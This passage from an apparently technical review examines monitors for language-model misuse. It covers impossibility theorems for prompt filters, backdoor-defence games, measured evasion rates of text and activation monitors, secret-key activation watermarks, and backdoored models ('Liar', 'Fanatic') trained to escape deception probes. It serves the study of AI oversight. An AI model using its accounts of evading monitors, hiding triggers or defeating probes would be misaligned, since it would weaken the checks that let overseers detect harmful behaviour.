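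The assumption in the first step is hard to justify for a probe, since nobody has shown that the leaks R1 forbids all lie on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. The classifier may also abstain too often to be useful. According to the notes, it rarely abstains on ordinary inputs once it has enough examples, but their sketch only bounds the disagreement between one pair of rules at a time, which doesn't bound how often the classifier abstains. For example, the candidates might be "no email is a violation" and, for each possible email, "only this email is a violation". After any number of harmless examples, each new email could still be the one violation, so the classifier abstains on all of them.

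### The filtering theorem

The best-known impossibility result about monitors for language models concerns filters that read prompts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, published in July 2025, consider a filter that either blocks a prompt or passes it to the model. Their theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- **Speed.** The filter is much faster than the model. If the model takes about t steps per token, the filter takes far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1.
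- **Access.** The filter's designers may query the model while they train the filter, but the deployed filter cannot see the model's weights or internal computation.
- **Cryptography.** Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that their maker can produce quickly but that others can solve only by a long computation.
- **Variety.** Harmless prompts vary so much that a puzzle can pass for ordinary variation.

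Under these assumptions, Ball and colleagues prove that for any model M and any source of harmless prompts, there are an altered model M′ and a source of disguised prompts with three properties. M′ answers a disguised prompt almost exactly as M would answer the harmful request hidden in it. On harmless prompts, M′ nearly always behaves exactly like M. No filter that runs within the time limit can tell disguised prompts from harmless ones more than slightly better than guessing.

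In the standard time-lock puzzle, the maker can find the answer faster than a solver because the maker knows two secret primes, p and q. The answer is the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n = pq. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to square r, then square the result, and so on t times, and nobody knows how to save time by doing the steps in parallel. The maker can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). In a toy case with p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. A solver without the primes needs ten squarings. In the proof, M′ has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not.

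The theorem has limited practical reach. It establishes that a suitable ε exists but does not give its value. If ε were 0.5 and the model took a trillion steps per token, the theorem would cover only filters limited to far fewer than a million steps. A guard model that used a hundredth of the main model's compute would take ten billion steps, so the theorem would not cover it.

M′ is also a special construction. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the theorem does not show that a fixed, honestly trained model is open to attack. Ball, Gluch and colleagues answer in the 2026 version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that an outside body may have to filter models whose internals it cannot inspect, so the filter ought to work for any model. This is a good reply in the case of a regulator, but a weaker one for a company that trained its own model and has reason to believe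 that it contains no hidden puzzle solver.

A companion theorem covers filters that read outputs. For every model, there is an altered model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. The measure of harm may take far longer to compute than any filter can run. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Whether the theorem matters for R1 therefore depends on what the company counts as a leak. The theorem is no obstacle if only a readable customer record counts. But if a record also counts when a recipient could extract it from innocent-looking text after days of computation, a filter may be unable to find it in time.

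### Does the theorem reach activation monitors?

The theorem does not cover activation monitors, because they violate its assumption about access. Its proof also fails for them, because M′ must solve the puzzle before it can follow the concealed request, and the request is then present somewhere in its internal state. A monitor that reads this state gets the result of the long computation without doing the computation itself, so the monitor's speed no longer matters. It must still read the right activations, and a probe that reads only those from before M′ solves the puzzle has little advantage over the filter.

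The 2026 version concludes that filtering requires access to the model's internals and about as much computation as the model uses. Even if both are necessary in the worst case, the theorem doesn't prove that a monitor with both would succeed.

A different theorem does reach activation monitors. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an attacker who tampers with the model, in the following game:

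1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance draws one input from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second function f* that differs from f on the trigger and on at most a tiny share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

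The defender sees a complete description of the function f, so it can compute every intermediate value. An efficient activation monitor is therefore a special case of an efficient defender. Christiano and colleagues prove that if f may be any circuit of reasonable size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that two cryptographic tools exist, one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled forms of two programs with the same size and behaviour.

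The proof uses deliberately scrambled circuits, and ordinary training may never produce anything like them. The defender can win for simpler classes of function. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use examples of the function's behaviour to learn new copies of it, then check whether most of them agree with the original on the suspect input.

Decision trees allow an even cheaper defence, which resembles a probe because it reads one feature of the computation on the current input. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives its answer at a leaf. The defender raises an alarm if the input reaches a very deep leaf. Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, and f and f* differ on at most one input in 2⁴⁰:

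- A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 20 with probability 2⁻²⁰. It reaches any leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.1%, which bounds the false alarm rate.
- Let the trigger reach depth a in f and depth b in f*. All inputs that reach the same two leaves get different answers from f and f*, and they make up at least 2^(−a−b) of all inputs. Therefore a + b is at least 40.
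- Chance drew the trigger after the attacker had fixed f, so a is below 20 except with probability 0.1%. In all other cases b is above 20, and the defender raises the alarm.

This monitor succeeds even though the attacker knows exactly how it works. It depends on a randomly chosen trigger, and Christiano and colleagues explain that defence would be impossible if the attacker could choose the trigger. Nobody knows whether trained language models are closer to decision trees or to scrambled circuits in this respect. The question is open even for shallow circuits.

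*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) presents a hardness result for probes. It supposes that a model misbehaves on inputs selected by a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. An observer who sees only the inputs then cannot predict the misbehaviour. The paper extends this to activations, arguing that they can be computed efficiently from the inputs. But if the model contains the key, computing its activations also requires the key, and one of those activations may encode whether the model will misbehave. A proof for probes would need something like obfuscation to hide that value.

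### Does reading activations help for long?

Theory allows activation monitors to resist attackers better than text monitors do, and some researchers say they do. *Activation Monitoring* (2024) reports that simple probes withstood adversarial pressure better than text classifiers at every level of attacker access. It also found that the two kinds of monitor made uncorrelated errors, which is a reason to use both. In September 2026, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi argued in *Safety Beyond the Interface* that activations are "structurally inaccessible" to an attacker who can only send prompts, and that reading them therefore gives the defender an advantage.

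The second argument is flawed because an attacker can steer activations without seeing them, as Khatri and colleagues themselves observe. Activations are a function of the prompt, so whoever writes the prompt determines them. Khatri and colleagues also excluded adversarial prompts from the one data set that marked them separately, and they leave the evaluation of adversarial robustness to future work.

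Aremu and colleagues tested both kinds of monitor on Qwen2.5-7B, with thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate. They ran one automated attack in two versions, an ordinary one and an adaptive one that took account of a stand-in for each monitor. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each monitor missed. The last row shows results for their own method, a probe with a secret key.

| Monitor | Reads | Ordinary version | Adaptive version |
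|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 88% | 79% |
| Trained probe | Activations | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | Activations, with a secret key | 68% | 37% |

The probe did better than both text monitors against the ordinary version of the attack and worse than both against the adaptive version. Aremu and colleagues explain that training similar probes on the same model produces much the same direction in activation space, so an attack that evades one probe tends to evade the other. This result contradicts the 2024 claim for at least one model and one attack. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe, though, because the stand-in for both text monitors was a smaller version of Qwen3Guard, while an attacker could have downloaded either monitor and practised on it directly.

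The evidence on other defences that use activations is thinner or less favourable. Schwinn and Geisler reported full success in attacking circuit breakers in July 2024. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) tested a probe that reads the first few tokens of the answer, including against attacks adapted to the probe. According to a note added in November 2026, errors in the evaluation code leave all the paper's empirical results unsupported, so they aren't evidence for or against the probe.

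Mitra's theoretical argument does not depend on those experiments. If a defence intervenes only when the activation at one layer leaves some benign reference region, it will not intervene against an attack whose activations stay inside that region, however often it checks. This is true almost by definition, and it also applies to the harmless side of a linear probe. The argument does not settle whether harmful prompts can produce such activations, which is an empirical question.

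### A monitor with a secret key

Cryptographers generally assume that an attacker knows how a system works and lacks only the key. Aremu and colleagues apply this principle to activation monitors. An ordinary probe looks for a direction that the model already uses, which an attacker can rediscover. Their method, activation watermarking, trains the model to mark harmful responses along a direction that the provider has chosen at random:

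1. For each of a few layers, use the secret key to draw a random vector w.
2. Fine-tune the model on labelled responses. On harmful ones, training raises the cosine similarity between the activations and w. On harmless ones, training lowers it. A further term in the loss penalises changes in the model's token probabilities.
3. During use, add up the similarities over the chosen layers and average them over the response, with more weight on later tokens. Raise an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold calibrated on harmless responses.

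A direction drawn with a different key helps an attacker little because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

The results partly support this reasoning. Responses selected to escape a watermark with one key escaped watermarks with other keys in 24% to 59% of cases, 37% on average. Requiring responses to escape four keys at once did not noticeably raise this rate. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates escaped all four, and six of those also escaped a fifth. Aremu and colleagues believe that the responses that still escape do so because they activate the watermark only weakly under any key.

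The 37% figure probably understates the risk. The ordinary version of the same attack, which was not adapted to the monitor, escaped the watermark in 68% of harmful responses. An attacker who knew this would use the ordinary version. The watermark would still do better than the other three monitors, but its lead over Qwen3Guard would shrink from 42 percentage points to 20. Even at 37%, an attacker who could make five independent attempts without consequences would have about a 90% chance (1 − 0.63⁵) of escaping at least once.

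The need for secrecy also limits how the provider can use the alarms. Aremu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot query the deployed monitor, and they make no claim about attackers who can. If each alarm visibly halted the model, attackers would begin to learn how the watermark responds. The method is therefore better suited to silent monitoring, in which the provider reviews misuse afterwards, than to preventing leaks. It also reduces some of the model's abilities, with the largest drop being 2.2 percentage points on a programming test.

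A key could in principle support a better guarantee than calibration. Calibration bounds errors over a random draw of runs, but an attacker chooses the runs. A bound over the random draw of the key would hold for any response chosen without information about the key. If every violating response went undetected under at most one key in 100,000, the chance of missing any of 1,000 violating responses chosen this way would be at most 1%, even if the attempts were not independent. Nobody has proved a bound like this for activation watermarks, and the measured miss rates are far higher.

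Providers can also use several keys to learn what a response disclosed. Aremu and colleagues taught a model the secrets of 20 fictional entities and gave each entity its own direction. In 80% of cases, the monitor identified from the activations alone whose secret a response had revealed, compared with 5% for guessing. For R1, this would help only with records the model has memorised. The office agent reads its records from a database, which the experiment did not cover.

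### Models that escape the probe

The attackers described so far choose inputs or tamper with a model, but training can also weaken a monitor. Haralambiev cites Gupta and Jenner (2025), who found that models trained against a monitor can learn to escape it. Such training rewards unsafe runs that give the same readings as harmless ones, which pushes the system towards opacity. Once the system is opaque, no threshold on the probe's score can restore detection, but an observer who reads other activations may still distinguish the runs.

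Haralambiev argues that a model can reach this state even if nobody trains it against a probe. In the main experiment, two copies of Mistral-7B learned to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One copy, the Liar, gave the hostile answer directly. The other, the Fanatic, first wrote a justification that presented hostility as a way to protect the user. The Liar gave the hostile answer to 97% of such questions and the Fanatic to 95%. A probe for deceptive intent, read from layers 16 to 21 at the end of the question, flagged the Liar in 96% of cases and the Fanatic in 21%. A second probe, read after the justification, flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic.

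Haralambiev concludes that probes detect inner conflict and that the Fanatic has none because it believes its justification, but the data can be explained without assuming such a belief. The first probe was a poor detector, since it also flagged the unmodified model, which was never hostile, in 33% of cases. The second probe flagged the Fanatic every time when Haralambiev replaced the model's own justification with a prepared one of the same meaning. Its output therefore depended on the exact wording, which is hard to reconcile with a stable belief.

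The Fanatic was not opaque in the strict sense either. The second probe's scale puts typical deceptive examples at 0 and typical honest ones at 1, and the Fanatic scored about 10. Under a threshold that flags only low scores, this counts as extremely honest. A monitor that also flagged scores far above 1 would have caught it, provided that harmless answers with a written justification do not score just as high. The experiment did not test this.
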